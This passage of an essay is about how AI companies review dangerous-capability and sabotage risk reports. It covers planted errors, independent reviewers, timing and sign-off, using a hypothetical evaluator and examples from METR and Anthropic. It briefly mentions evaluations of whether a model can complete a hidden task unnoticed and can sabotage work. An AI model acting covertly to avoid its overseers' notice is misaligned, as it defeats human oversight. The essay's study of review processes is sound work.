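Organizations can also send criticism from earlier layers up with the report. Anthropic's policy requires that internal feedback on a Risk Report reach the CEO, the board and the trust. If Ruth's team lead had doubts about the ten break-ins, the executive would see those doubts even if the committee did not agree with them.

The drawback is that later reviewers may stop looking for problems themselves. For Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, an internal team checked the facts and redid some of the analysis. According to a speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, both this team and METR disagreed with some details but agreed with the conclusion. However, METR had received a draft of the internal team's review (METR, 2025), so the two opinions were not fully independent. An outside reviewer could write down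 its own concerns before reading the earlier review, and still benefit from that review's criticism.

### What people should learn late

Suppose the executive tells the team that the model looks safe before Ruth has decided whether to include the trial with the amateurs. The experiments by Duh and colleagues and by Wilks suggest that she would then be more likely to leave the trial out, or to read its results as less worrying. The executive should therefore say nothing about the model until Ruth has written her report and the committee has judged it.

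This has limits, because everyone at the company knows that it makes money by releasing models. But the company can at least set its criteria before anyone sees the results. OpenAI does this with "indicative thresholds", which are scores that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Ruth's company did the same when it chose 10 solved tasks as the trigger for an investigation.

Neutral wording also helps keep preferences from influencing the evidence. METR found leading language in Anthropic's staff survey and recommended more neutral questions. It also suggested either adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting employees give any percentage.

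The case for hiding Ruth's name and conclusion is weaker, because hiding them might solve a problem that is often small. In Tan and Jamal's experiment, names affected only the average managers. In Frank and Hoffman's, the preparer's figure significantly influenced reviewers only when they also knew the preparer's feelings.

Hiding the name also removes useful context, since familiarity with the preparer helped Asare and McDaniel's reviewers on a complex task. Ruth's team lead will recognise her work even without her name on it.

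As an easy compromise, each committee member could read the methods and results and write down how likely it is that the model could help an amateur, before reading Ruth's conclusion and learning who ran the tests. Someone who has to estimate that probability from ten failed tasks, each attempted only once, is more likely to notice how little the failures rule out. This is a plausible guess that the audit experiments did not test.

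### Questions and follow-up

Auditors who expected to meet their reviewer made better judgments than those who expected an electronic review. If Ruth knows that the committee will question her in person, she may count the solved tasks again the night before. The committee can also ask questions that the report wouldn't prompt, such as "Did you run anything that you left out?" Ruth could lie, but she would find that harder than leaving out a trial she considered flawed.

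METR's work with Anthropic shows what questioning can add, though much of the questioning was in writing. For its first review in 2026, METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and discussed them with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The answers led METR to drop three objections and downgrade another, but also revealed weaknesses. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although Anthropic had done a basic human check of those.

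Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than reported, which made METR slightly less worried about this ability. But the flaws made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. Ruth's committee should respond to the dropped digit in the same way, by correcting the number and then checking the rest of the report more closely.

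Duh and colleagues found that meetings can also increase the slant towards a manager's known view, so live questioning is safest when the questioners haven't revealed what they hope to hear.

Someone then has to check that Ruth acts on the committee's notes. If the committee asks for more attempts, she might reply that more attempts would not change the result. The committee should therefore ask for the new log and treat the note as open until the log arrives. It should also send its notes promptly, since the preparers in Lambert and Agoglia's study put less effort into answering late notes.

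Two published reviews recorded what happened to the reviewers' comments. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that people could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the assessors saw records of the model's attempts over several weeks. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

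METR did something similar by writing two versions of its review. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones in the second version. Readers can compare the versions to see which problems the revision fixed.

### Time and delay

Suppose the committee has five days to review Ruth's report, but she finishes it four days late. If the release date is fixed, the committee has only one day to review it. Under protected review time, the five days start when the file is complete, so the release is delayed instead. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and reported that the delay had improved their quality.

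Since hardly any experiments have varied reviewers' hours, a company can't tell from the audit evidence whether five days is better than three.

Outside review takes longer. In its first review of 2026, METR delivered its findings about three weeks after receiving the report. Its second review took more than seven weeks. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. Waiting for everyone to agree could take even longer, so Anthropic published its first sabotage report with some disagreements unresolved instead of "delaying to await consensus".

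Reviewing after release avoids the delay, but it lets reviewers rely on evidence that an executive deciding whether to release Ruth's model can't have, such as a record of public use. In the summary of its first review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In its second review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

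Some reviews can be done without delaying a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A periodic review could reveal that a company's evaluators routinely allow too few attempts, but it might come too late for Ruth's report.

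### Planting errors on purpose

Ruth's company doesn't know whether its committee catches 60% of errors or 20%. It could find out by planting errors, as audit researchers do. The audit evidence suggests that guessing won't work, since partners significantly overestimated how many errors their subordinates would catch. Feedback on colleagues' actual performance made auditors less overconfident about those colleagues, but the researchers did not test whether the auditors then caught more errors.

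Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), and about 6 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Real errors, especially omissions, may also be harder to find than planted ones.

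The saboteur experiment is the closest published trial at an AI developer, but Treutlein and colleagues planted flaws in models rather than in reports. METR has recommended red-teaming several of Anthropic's review processes by deliberately trying to get problems past them. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to test its auditing methods this way.

The main objection is that planted errors can damage trust. Ruth may resent having mistakes put into her report, and the committee may treat reviewing as a game. If the company punishes people for missing planted errors, it may also discourage them from reporting real ones, as the blaming office did in the experiment by Gold and colleagues. The company should therefore announce the practice in advance and use the results to judge the process rather than individuals.

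A planted error could also influence a release if nobody removes it, so someone outside the approval chain has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before the executive decides. This makes it hard to test the executive on a live report, so the company would need to use practice reports instead.

A gentler method is to have two people review the same report separately and compare their lists. If one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 5 are on both lists, the second person found half of the first person's errors. This suggests a total of about 16 errors (8 ÷ 0.5), of which the two have found 13. The estimate will be too low if both tend to notice the same errors. Neither reviewer will find the missing trial by reading the report.

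### Who is responsible when everyone signs?

When three people sign Ruth's report, each can assume that someone else opened the log. Dividing the work by subject can make this worse. After OpenAI spread the work of its Preparedness team across other teams, The Next Web wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

Audit firms deal with this partly by making the engagement partner responsible for the whole audit. An AI company could also have each signer record what they checked. The team lead might write "recounted the solved tasks from the log", and a committee member might write "read the report only". The executive could then see that nobody had questioned the number of attempts. This idea is speculative, and busy people might record checks they never made, as some preparers did when they answered late review notes.

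People who don't sign the report can also catch omissions. Whoever ran the trial with the amateurs would notice at once that it was missing from Ruth's report. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously. Ruth's company could circulate a draft before the executive signs, while a correction could still affect the release.

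The executive may not be worth counting as a check on errors. If the team lead and the committee work independently and each catch 60% of errors, 16% reach the executive. An executive who catches 20% of those lowers the share that gets through only to 12.8%. The executive might do more good by making sure the committee has the log, the full list of tests and enough days to read them, and then deciding whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk.
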